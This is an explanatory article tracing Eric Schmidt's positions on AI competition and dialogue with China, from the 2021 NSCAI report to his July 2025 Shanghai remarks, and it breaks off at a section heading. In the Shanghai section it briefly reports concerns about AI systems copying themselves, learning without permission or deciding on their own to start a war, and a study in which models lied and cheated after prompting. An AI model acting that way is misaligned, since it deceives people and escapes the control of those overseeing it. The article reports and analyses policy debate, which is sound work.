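# Eric Schmidt on AI and China: from the 2021 US commission report to his 2025 call for dialogue in Shanghai

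## The US commission on AI and its 2021 report on competition with China

Eric Schmidt is an American businessman who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since become a prominent outside adviser to the US government on artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that he chaired, told Congress and the President that the United States was unprepared for a competition with China over AI and had to win it. In July 2025 Schmidt told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every year with Chinese government backing, that the two countries should talk and cooperate to keep AI under human control. The commission's final report also proposed talks with China, which summaries often leave out, so his 2025 position may be less of a reversal than it appears.

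Schmidt was at first optimistic about China. After a major cyberattack on Google in 2009, he wanted the company to stay in the mainland and, as he put it, "help China to be more open". He lost the argument, and Google moved its operations to Hong Kong. *The Bridge Builder*, a profile for the magazine The Wire China (Northrop, 2022), placed his change of view between 2018 and 2021, roughly the years of the commission.

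Around 2016 Ash Carter, then secretary of defence, persuaded Schmidt to chair the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on new technology. Schmidt toured more than 100 military bases, and at one in Qatar he found staff scheduling refuelling flights on whiteboards. Yll Bajraktari, who met him in that period and later became the commission's executive director, told Northrop that Schmidt saw a growing gap between technology inside and outside government. This concern was more about the US government than about China, and much of the commission's later advice addressed it.

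### The commission and its mandate

Congress created the commission in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2019. The American Institute of Physics named Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, welcomed the commission but said that, because of those appointments, his administration would treat it as independent of the executive branch. The commission had a budget of $10 million, according to C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*. Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he became chair.

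The membership leaned towards the technology industry. According to NSCAI's list of commissioners, Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt, and a Democratic senator nominated the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Four other commissioners came from large sellers of cloud computing: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, was a former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm and had earlier studied existential risks at Oxford.

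NSCAI (2020) listed in its organisational papers the ten subjects that Congress wanted it to study. They included US competitiveness in AI, ways to "maintain a technological advantage", international cooperation, and the risks of military AI, such as the escalation of a conflict. None of the ten mentions China, whereas the final report, which runs to about 750 pages, mentions it more than 600 times, according to Northrop. Congress presumably had a rival in mind when it asked how to keep an advantage, so the commission was mostly naming that rival rather than introducing the theme of competition. Still, Paul Lekas, who worked on the commission's staff, told Northrop that its work "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense".

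Schmidt made similar arguments before the commission finished. In a February 2020 New York Times opinion piece, he urged the US government to "get back in the game in a serious way" (The Next Web, *Eric Schmidt says big tech needs government help*, 2020). That August he warned that Chinese leadership in AI could spread "high-tech authoritarianism" around the world. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, noted that Schmidt and several politicians appeared to be stoking fear of China partly to create urgency about research funding.

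Before the report came out, Schmidt also publicly supported competing and cooperating with China at once. In a September 2020 interview for the BBC's *Ex-Google boss Eric Schmidt*, he said the right strategy was a "rivalry partnership", in which the United States would "collaborate with China, while also competing with them". He also expected US bans on Chinese technology firms to make China invest more in its own manufacturing. The final report cites his August 2020 essay, "Building a New Technological Relationship and Rivalry", in a footnote to its description of the ties between American and Chinese academics, innovators and markets as deep and often mutually beneficial.

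### The argument for winning

The commissioners voted to approve the final report on Monday 1 March 2021, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). They argued that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an edge in any field, civilian or military. AI would therefore be, in the words of NSCAI's *Final Report*, "a source of enormous power for the companies and countries that harness" it. The commissioners added that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". This claim matters because coming second for a few years may do little harm unless a lead in AI compounds, making it steadily harder to catch up. In the executive summary, they listed the point among things "we know" and gave no argument for it.

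The commission (NSCAI) wrote that US technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. Chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, said that the leading indexes generally still put the United States ahead, but that "the gap is closing quickly" and China stood "a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States" as the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. The executive summary was firmer, saying that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States within ten years "if current trends do not change". Both statements were qualified, although readers often took them as flat predictions.

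Chapter 9 lists many Chinese contributions to AI, from language processing to respected research papers, and then says, "None of this would concern us from a national security perspective" if China did not have an authoritarian government that threatens American interests. Schmidt and Work made the same point at the front of the report, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. "The AI competition is also a values competition," they wrote, and they called China's use of AI for surveillance at home "a chilling precedent". They concluded that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

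This is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them must win. The commissioners did qualify the metaphor, writing that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon". Schmidt and Work also wanted the United States to "race together with partners" on projects that benefit humanity, such as finding vaccines, though they did not say whether China could be one. But people remembered the demand to win, and the language is still used in Washington. The Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

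The report seems to reflect Schmidt's own views as well as the commission's, because he and three fellow commissioners made the same case to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. Their *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) repeated the report's executive summary almost word for word, including the line that China is "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest".

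### Money, chips and export controls

The commissioners wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026. Vanian reported that in February 2020 the White House had planned to reach $2 billion a year by 2022. Doubling that every year gives $32 billion in 2026. Another $8 billion a year for defence research brought the total to $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment".

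NSCAI set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. A generation is one step in the manufacturing process that makes chips faster and denser. The commissioners also wanted several sources of advanced chip production inside the United States, because most of the world's best chips came from one factory, evidently in Taiwan, which Schmidt and Work noted was only 110 miles from China. They estimated that reviving American production would cost perhaps $35 billion in federal money.

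The commission wanted the Defense Department, by 2025, to have common digital infrastructure, a workforce able to use it and faster ways of buying software, and to have given up some older weapons that did not suit AI-enabled warfare. Schmidt and Work wanted the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by the same year. A new Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president would coordinate the whole effort.

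Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the machines that make them. In chapter 14 of the NSCAI report, *Technology Protection*, the commissioners wanted these controls to keep sensitive equipment from rivals and to slow those rivals' efforts to build industries of their own. The second aim is more ambitious because it also targets what China could later make for itself. The commissioners wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse, as a rule, to license exports to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A commission official told Reuters that the matter "boils down to semiconductors", in a story The Financial Express published as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

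For AI chips themselves, NSCAI made a narrower proposal: reporting rules and controls on particular uses, to keep American chips from being used in human rights abuses. The commissioners acknowledged that export controls had limits. Civilian and military AI share the same parts, the two economies are closely connected, and the Commerce Department had not yet identified any "emerging or foundational" technologies, as a 2018 law required. Controls had to protect sensitive technology without being so tight that they hurt American firms.

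Congress took up much of this quickly. By June 2022, Northrop reported, 54 pieces of legislation that the commission had drafted were law.

### What the commission proposed to discuss with China

NSCAI preferred "targeted disentanglement" from China, meaning separation in a few sectors that matter for security, to a complete break. In chapter 9, it wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". One reason it gave for keeping most research ties was that between 85% and 90% of the Chinese students who earn doctorates at American universities stay in the United States afterwards.

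In the same chapter, the commission proposed a Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue, a regular, high-level diplomatic meeting between the two governments. One aim was to find areas where the countries could use new technology together on shared problems such as climate change and natural disasters. The other was to "air a discrete set of concerns around specific uses of emerging technologies" while officials on both sides got to know each other and set up procedures.

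NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action*, the companion text with instructions for each agency, gives the details. The State Department would lead, working with the White House science office. The cooperative half of the agenda covered climate, health and medical data, food safety and disaster relief, with exchanges of staff and shared data for agreed research projects. The contentious half covered data privacy, supply chains, technical standards and intellectual property, and officials were to draw up a roadmap with milestones for each. The commissioners said the United States should first invest at home, protect its critical technologies and line up its allies, and could then cooperate with China "from a position of strength" wherever that served American interests.

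The commission proposed a separate Strategic Security Dialogue for military matters. The United States already held such talks with Russia, mostly about nuclear weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of the commission's report, says there was no Chinese equivalent "as China has resisted U.S. attempts to establish one for nearly a decade". The commissioners thought this might be changing, because Chinese experts had recently joined several unofficial meetings on the safety of military AI. In the dialogue, American officials would explain how an unsafe system could start or widen a conflict by accident, press for rigorous testing, and exchange views on where a conventional war might escalate. The commissioners wanted to keep this dialogue apart from the scientific one so that disputes over trade or politics would not interrupt talks about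 avoiding war.

They also proposed a pledge. The United States should state publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and press Russia and China to say the same. Nobody could verify such a promise, NSCAI admitted, but it might help anyway. Each government's main reason to automate a nuclear launch is the fear that the other has done so. If each has some confidence that the other has not, that reason weakens, and both are safer. (The commissioners accepted AI in supporting roles, such as early warning of a missile launch.)

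The commission wrote that it "does not support a global prohibition" on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each step. It argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are well tested and a human commander has authorised their use, but it doubted that US rivals tested theirs as carefully. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, quoted a further reason, that Russian or Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones".

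That is in tension with the nuclear pledge, which would also have depended on unverifiable promises from Moscow and Beijing. The two positions can be reconciled, because the pledge would not have required the United States to give up anything it wanted to keep, whereas a weapons ban would have taken away systems it meant to use. But that explanation rests on American interests at least as much as on Chinese reliability. The commissioners also asked for research into ways of verifying future arms control agreements on AI, which suggests that they saw the problem as partly technical.

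The idea of talking to China about escalation came partly from outside the commission. According to Klare, arms control experts met the commission's representatives in November 2020 and urged them to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions and to seek strategic talks with China as well as Russia. The final report included their advice in some form.

The commission did recommend talks with China, but as a minor measure in service of the competition. Schmidt and Work's letter does not mention a dialogue with China. The executive summary includes the nuclear pledge and a brief call for "venues to discuss AI's impact on crisis stability with competitors", and the testimony to Congress follows it. None of the three mentions the Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue. It first appears in chapter 9, where the commissioners listed "continued cooperation with competitors" as one of two prerequisites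 for winning. The two dialogues dealt with particular uses of technology and with weapons, and neither had keeping advanced AI in general under human control on its agenda.

### Objections to the race framing

Some early readers noticed the report's balance. Klein, in *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, told readers of the South China Morning Post that the commission wanted to compete directly with China without cutting all research and business ties. Others saw a new Cold War. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the report's warnings to the American alarm about a missile "gap" with the Soviet Union. It predicted that universities would become outposts of the Defense Department and that Chinese scholars would have to leave the country. The commissioners had proposed nothing so sweeping, and the article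 acknowledged that they opposed cutting all scientific links. The worry about discrimination was better founded, because the commissioners wanted stricter visa checks on researchers with ties to foreign militaries.

Jeffrey Ding, then a Stanford researcher who wrote a newsletter on Chinese AI, disputed the facts behind the framing. "There is an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities," he told Northrop, whereas he saw "the U.S. having an enduring lead". He did not expect China to overtake the US, or AI to have a huge effect on security or the economy within ten years.

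More than half of the commission's decade has now passed, and the evidence so far favors Ding on the first point. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a separate commission that advises Congress on China, found that the best American models were still slightly ahead on key benchmarks. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put the Chinese lag at several months or more. But a lead of months is small, and USCC also found that the gap "narrowed dramatically in 2025", the trend the commissioners warned about. Ding's expectation that AI would matter little by the early 2030s looks much less plausible than it did in 2022.

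Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that American officials could not sensibly call China's use of AI awful and also declare a race with China. "In a race, two people are running to the same thing," he said. Bajraktari replied that the report "really makes clear that ultimately, this competition is about values", and pointed out that two of its 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use. In his view, the United States competes by building AI according to its own norms.

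The reply is partly convincing, because two countries can want the same tool for different ends, and the commissioners plainly thought that more capable AI would serve whichever government had it. But Bajraktari did not explain how anyone would know that the United States had won. The commission set targets for money, chips and military readiness, and a country could meet all of them while using AI in ways that the commissioners deplored in China. Daniel Remler, a more recent critic who is more alarmed about Chinese systems, argues in a CNAS report (2026) that the risks from China's advanced AI are serious whoever is ahead, and that to respond well, policymakers need to stop thinking in the relative terms of an "AI race".

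The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the commission to obtain its records, and the group's litigation director, John Davisson, complained to Northrop that "the industry has been steering the ship". In 2022 Schmidt still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock, and he had argued that Washington should worry less about antitrust cases against large technology companies and more about beating China. His spokesperson said that his work complied with all legal and ethical rules, and Northrop found no evidence that companies he had invested in received special treatment. An interest in the conclusion is a reason to look harder at the parts the commissioners asserted without much argument, above all the claim that whoever leads in AI first will keep the lead, though that interest does not make the conclusion wrong.

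## Schmidt's public views between the report and Shanghai, 2021 to mid-2025

Schmidt promoted the report as soon as it was out, and he argued in the same conversations for both beating China and living with it. "We need a plan to win, or at least not lose," he said in the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021), a podcast interview from 17 March. He thought the competition had moved from aircraft carriers and nuclear bombs to "global platform dominance", meaning control of the technologies on which everyone else builds products. His example was 5G, the mobile network standard. He said China had 720,000 base stations and the United States about 50,000, and he doubted that the United States could catch up. He also repeated the commission's goal of a two-generation lead in chips.

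In the same interview he complained about people whose pronouncements on China sounded like the Cold War. "We're not at war with China, we are competing with China," he said, and he thought that ending all trade in goods "would be crazy" because it would raise American prices and hurt China too. He expected the relationship to develop like the one between Apple and the Chinese government, who would each prefer to do without the other but can't, so they have "a lot of yelling" and keep making phones. His argument for coexistence rested on commercial self-interest, not on the shared danger from AI that later became his main reason for talking to China.

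### The Special Competitive Studies Project and the competitive line

In October 2021 Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that carries on the commission's work. Its stated purpose was to strengthen "America's long-term global competitiveness" (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, joined the board, as did Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, who had held senior security posts under Obama and Trump respectively. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, reported that Schmidt was committing his own money and that the team behind the commission's report would continue.

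The new group kept the same message. At a press briefing in September 2022, Work called the technology competition critical to democracies worldwide and said "we must win it", according to a George Washington University transcript (2022). Schmidt had been just as direct that spring, while lobbying Congress for an academy that would train technologists in return for five years of government service. Asked about antitrust in Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm* (2022), he called it a domestic matter and said, "The real issue is we need to compete against China and win."

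Schmidt explained his view by pointing to China's public statements. In written comments to Northrop in 2022, he cited its goal of dominance in AI, quantum computing and robotics, and he had told the Hoover hosts, "I'm just going to believe what they say." Published plans are good evidence of what a government wants but weaker evidence that it will succeed, which was Jeffrey Ding's objection to the commission.

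Schmidt also used competition with China as an argument against slowing down AI development at home. In April 2024, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, published an investigation titled *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. It quotes a December 2021 interview in which he proposed waiting "until something bad happens" before regulating AI. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," he said. When some researchers and executives called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, he objected that it would "simply benefit China".

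### Kissinger and the case for limits

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who arranged the American opening to China in the early 1970s, influenced both sides of Schmidt's thinking. Yll Bajraktari, who ran the commission's staff and then SCSP, told senators that he and Schmidt had set up SCSP at Kissinger's urging. He said they modeled it on a project that Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller led in the late 1950s, which helped shape US Cold War strategy.

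Henry Kissinger had spent much of his career negotiating with rivals, and that experience is plain in *The Age of AI* (2021), which Schmidt wrote with him and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. The book's chapter on security calls for leaders of rival countries to talk regularly, as American and Soviet leaders once did, about the kinds of war they do not want to fight. It also calls for the major powers to explain their doctrines for AI and cyber weapons to each other, and to find ways of giving leaders more time to decide in a crisis. This is close to the Strategic Security Dialogue that the commission had proposed eight months earlier, though the book gave the idea more prominence.

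Writing under his own name, Schmidt went a little further than the commission. In a spring 2022 essay for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote, "Even as they compete, rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities." The commission had wanted to discuss particular uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on capabilities would restrict what the systems can do, whoever runs them. Schmidt was therefore suggesting some mutual restraint on AI itself three years before Shanghai, though the essay was otherwise about how to stay ahead. He called the stakes of the commercial competition "immense" (Schmidt, 2022) and supported "selective decoupling" from China, continued collaboration where both countries had something to gain, and a national strategy to preserve American leadership.

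Kissinger died in November 2023. *Genesis*, which he wrote with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, came out a year later. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, heard Schmidt present the book at the Library of Congress, read it, and called a hearing as a result. Guthrie summed up the message as "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI" (committee transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). He was summarizing the talk and the book together, and his summary is a poor guide to what Kissinger thought about diplomacy, but it suggests that the part of Schmidt's position reaching Congress was about competition with China.

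### Investments and meetings in China

By then Schmidt's critics had another explanation for his mixed messages, his financial ties to China. The Tech Transparency Project found in tax filings that a non-profit controlled by Schmidt and his wife, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, put nearly $17 million into a fund called Gaoling Feeder in 2019, while he was chairing the commission. Gaoling Feeder passed investors' money to a larger fund belonging to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with holdings in Alibaba and Baidu, both of which develop AI. Hillhouse had also led a $55 million investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition technology the Chinese police use. The non-profit still held more than $16 million in the feeder fund at its latest filing. SCSP operates as one of the non-profit's programmes.

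The filings confirm the investment and its timing, which is awkward because Schmidt was warning about Chinese surveillance in those years. They do not show that he picked any of the Chinese companies or that the holding affected his advice. The sum invested equalled about a third of one per cent of the Alphabet stock he still owned in 2022, and the commission's recommendations on chips would have hurt Chinese AI firms. If his money biased the commission, his American holdings are the more likely cause.

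The group also obtained emails from September 2019 through a freedom of information request. In them, an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private venture and philanthropic organisation, asked a research director at the commission to suggest people Schmidt might meet about AI "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November. The director replied the same day that they would be "happy to help out". The employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing.

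As a special government employee, Schmidt was not allowed to have subordinates spend official time on his private business. The emails show that his private staff asked for such help and that a commission employee agreed to give it. They do not show which names the commission's staff suggested. The government redacted the names of the people who received the tasks, so the emails also do not show whether public employees did the work. The Tech Transparency Project wrote only that the arrangement "could run afoul" of ethics rules.

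On the 2019 trip, Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invests in Chinese AI companies, and appeared at a round table with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. A House committee began investigating Shen's firm in 2023. Schmidt also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a summary from Tsinghua University, which hosted the meeting, he told Fu that the United States "should not treat China as an enemy, but as a competitor".

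The Tech Transparency Project described this as a "two-track approach", with Schmidt giving warnings in Washington while being friendly in Beijing. His investments do show that contrast. But what he reportedly told Fu in 2019 is nearly the same as what he said on the Hoover podcast in 2021, so on this point, at least, his private and public statements were consistent. SCSP declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

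### The Harvard forum of November 2024

In October 2023 Schmidt told an audience at Harvard's Institute of Politics that the United States was ahead of China in AI. He returned on 18 November 2024 and said the United States was falling behind. At that second event he told the moderator, Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of US–China relations, that a sequel to his book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area".

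According to The Harvard Crimson, Schmidt gave several reasons. Like the United States, China had skilled engineers, powerful chips and large amounts of data, and it had more electricity for training models. Its government also subsidised AI companies heavily. Export controls on chips, meanwhile, had stopped working as well as he had hoped. In the Hoover interview, he had said that software would inevitably leak and that chips were the place to hold a lead. Now he said that restricting hardware had "worked for a while", but that Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off".

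He then talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. "It does matter who's first," he said. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified." The commission had asserted that leads in AI compound but had not explained why. Schmidt now argued that AGI systems could work as "AI scientists", making discoveries much faster than people can, so the first country to have them would pull away from the second. This explanation strengthens the argument, which still depends on how much faster the discoveries come and how long the other country takes to copy them.

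At the same event he discussed agreements between the two countries on regulating AI. He said the "most obvious restriction" would cover "automatic weapons systems", because an AI system with direct access to weapons "could decide on its own to launch a war". The commission had opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but his position may be closer to the commission's than it sounds. He was worried about a machine starting a war, which the commission also wanted to prevent when it proposed that only humans should authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A ban on AI starting wars would still allow autonomous drones sent out by a human commander, and he did not say at Harvard whether he would ban those.

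The two halves of the Harvard talk are in tension. If a few months' lead in AGI could decide the balance of power, neither government has much reason to accept a limit that might delay it by that long. A ban on AI launching attacks avoids this problem because a country can agree to it and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Schmidt took up that problem four months later in a paper with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considered what governments should do about superintelligence, defined as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

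Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a secret or crash US government programme to build it, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a programme for AGI. They thought China would try to stop the programme before it finished, because success might give the United States lasting dominance over China, and losing control of the technology might harm everyone, including China. China would almost certainly notice the programme, because the data centres it needs are huge and visible from space. A programme meant to make the United States safer could therefore lead to conflict with China.

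They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Just as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, under MAIM each side holds back from a bid for superintelligence because the other would wreck the project before it was done. The rival might start by spying on the project, then covertly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The authors thought this already described the position of the leading AI powers. To make it safer, they wanted governments to make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and find ways to check on each other's projects.

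Deterrence was the first part of their strategy. The second was nonproliferation, which meant keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding the trained parameters of powerful models, and building safeguards into the models. The third was competitiveness, where their advice resembled the commission's. They recommended making AI chips at home in case war cut off Taiwan, securing the supply of drones, and bringing AI into the armed forces.

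Most of this is a plan for managing a rivalry. MAIM requires the ability and willingness to sabotage, but no treaty or trust. The rivals must still communicate, because a threat cannot deter a government that does not know what would trigger it, and because both countries have an interest in keeping AI-designed weapons from terrorists. The paper also ends with the hope of détente, in which a richer and calmer world could develop superintelligence slowly under the supervision of several countries. It differs most from the commission in its goal. The commissioners wanted the United States to win, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors argued that trying to win outright on superintelligence would endanger the country that tried.

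A policy of threatening sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence and credits it with slowing both sides, where a race would speed them up. But it also warns that deterrence "threatens military escalation". If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would produce "a dangerously unstable situation".

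In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered general criticism of the model by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argued that governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the useful work is in making those threats stable. They are probably right about the motive, but it would also push a government towards missiles once subtler methods had failed. The objection therefore still stands for well-protected data centres, and it gives both countries a reason to negotiate before building them.

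### What Schmidt told Congress in April 2025

Schmidt and Wang testified at Guthrie's hearing on energy for AI on 9 April 2025, about a month after the paper came out. In his opening statement, Schmidt said that superintelligence could arrive within a decade and that "it is crucial that America get there first". He said he was "much more concerned about this" than about Taiwan, because a Chinese lead in superintelligence would change the balance of power in ways that nobody could predict or handle.

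This is hard to reconcile with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which had argued that a rival would sabotage any project that looked likely to give one country superintelligence first. Chinese officials would have little reason to care whether a company or a government ran the project. Still, competitiveness was a third of the paper's plan, and one can oppose a government crash programme while wanting American companies to be ahead. Schmidt seems to have adjusted his emphasis for a committee that wanted to hear about winning. Later in the hearing he told members that the best response to Chinese AI was "more offense, not more defense", and that they should "invest, invest, invest to stay ahead".

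His estimate of who was ahead had also changed again. Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, told the committee that "the United States holds an edge today", though a fragile one. Five months earlier he had put China ahead. His estimate of the American position had improved even though the Chinese company DeepSeek had since surprised the industry with models that he now described as on a par with some of the best. His advice had stayed the same through all three estimates since October 2023, which suggests that it did not depend much on the exact state of the race.

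Schmidt's written testimony plainly called for both competition and dialogue with China. "We are in a race, and we must win," he wrote on the first page. Three pages later, after a passage on China's ambitions, he added that "dialogue remains crucial" and that the two countries needed channels to deal with "shared existential risks like AI enabling bioterrorism or accidental escalation". In the next sentence he returned to the need to "compete vigorously". He did not mention dialogue in his spoken opening statement to the members.

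In the Hoover interview, Schmidt had defended ties with China on grounds of trade. His few lines on the subject to Congress in April 2025 made a clearly different argument, that AI could endanger both countries and that they had to talk about it. In a separate passage about AGI, he wrote that "humans, not machines" must remain in control, particularly of lethal systems, but he did not yet propose human control as a subject for talks with China.

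## What Schmidt said in Shanghai in July 2025 and how it compares with the report

Schmidt spoke at the opening of WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, less than four months after telling Congress that America had to reach superintelligence first. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had released its AI Action Plan, which emphasised American leadership in setting global AI standards, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. At the conference, China released its own Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed making the United Nations the main channel for international rules. Its 13 proposals included shared safety testing and exchanges of information about threats. But the plan came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found no sign of which agencies would carry it out.

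China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the conference and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). He also proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation with provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and China launched it a year later (Jamestown Foundation, 2026). Li said that humans should always control AI, so Schmidt's call for human control at the same ceremony matched what the Chinese government already said in public.

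Two days before the opening, Schmidt had met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the group of 24 officials near the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Three others joined him: Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI; the computer scientist Andrew Yao; and Craig Mundie, Schmidt's co-author on *Genesis*. The official summary that Geopolitechs translated gives only their joint view that development and safety matter equally and need global cooperation, so it does not show what Schmidt himself told Chen.

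### The conversation with Harry Shum

At the opening, Schmidt spoke with Harry Shum, a former head of AI and research at Microsoft, who had interviewed Henry Kissinger for the 2021 conference. No transcript or recording appears to be public. The detailed accounts come mostly from the organisers and Chinese media, so the topics are more certain than the exact words.

Schmidt started from the idea that countries can cooperate if they want the same thing. According to the organisers' press release (WAIC, 2025), he named three interests the United States and China share: global stability, preventing war and keeping humans in control of AI. *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (China Daily, 2025) reports that he cited Kissinger's view that "as long as both sides have common goals, they can reach an agreement". His example was the opening of diplomatic relations between the United States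 and China, which began with no trust at all.

The example only partly supports his argument. In the early 1970s the United States and China both feared the Soviet Union, and they were not competing with each other for the lead in an important technology. In Schmidt's argument, uncontrolled AI replaces the Soviet Union as the common danger. But the two countries are developing AI themselves, and each hopes to gain from it.

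Schmidt wanted talks about the possibility that AI might control weapons, copy itself, or learn without permission. A system that can copy itself to other computers is hard to switch off, and one that keeps learning may gain abilities that nobody has tested. Accounts differ on what he thought should happen next. Geopolitechs reported that the response "shouldn't be a simple shutdown" but a dialogue, whereas WAIC wrote that what was needed was "not simply to halt development". Switching off a dangerous system is very different from pausing research, though both versions probably come from the same remark. Talks would be too slow to help if a system were already copying itself, so his idea makes most sense as a call for governments to agree in advance on what they would do.

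Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, added that Schmidt proposed personnel exchanges, work on non-proliferation, and red lines, meaning limits that no developer should cross. According to Geopolitechs, he admitted that it was still unclear where the red lines should be. A group of Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts had just called for such limits in a statement they named the Shanghai Consensus. The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, and Fu Ying, the former diplomat whom Schmidt had met in 2019.

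Schmidt said there was no method yet to make AI follow rules reliably, according to *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025). He mentioned an American study, not named in the accounts, in which models lied and cheated after a little prompting. Ideally, he said, developers would train AI so that it "never learns to do bad things". WAIC described this as using alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, to produce models that are incapable of violating those values.

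That is much more than alignment methods can do, and it may be impossible for some kinds of knowledge, because knowing how drugs work includes knowing something about poisons. The problem also limits what an agreement between governments could achieve, since they can promise to restrict what people build and how they use it but cannot yet promise that the AI itself will stay within those limits.

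The two men also discussed China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Schmidt noted that most leading Chinese models are open, unlike the American ones, and recalled that Google had made its Android phone software open source while he was chief executive. He thought openness let more people contribute, but said that users can remove the safety restrictions from an open model, while a company can keep more control over a closed one. WAIC reported that he did not want to give up openness and proposed that countries work together on better safeguards.

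This fits awkwardly with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which called on governments to guard the parameters of powerful models so that terrorists could not get them. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can take it back. Schmidt could, without contradiction, support open release for weaker models and oppose it for the most dangerous ones, but he does not say in any of the accounts where the line should be. In January 2025 he had also argued in the Washington Post that the United States should invest in open-source AI to counter DeepSeek, as Fortune (2025) reported.

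Schmidt defended competition in Shanghai too. He said Google's rivalry with Microsoft and Apple had been fierce and that the whole industry had progressed because of it. In WAIC's account, he applied the same principle to countries, which is close to the "rivalry partnership" he had described to the BBC in 2020. But Google, Microsoft and Apple competed under laws that courts could enforce. No court can enforce limits on competition between the United States and China, so any limits would have to come from the kind of agreement he was asking for.

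### How good the evidence is

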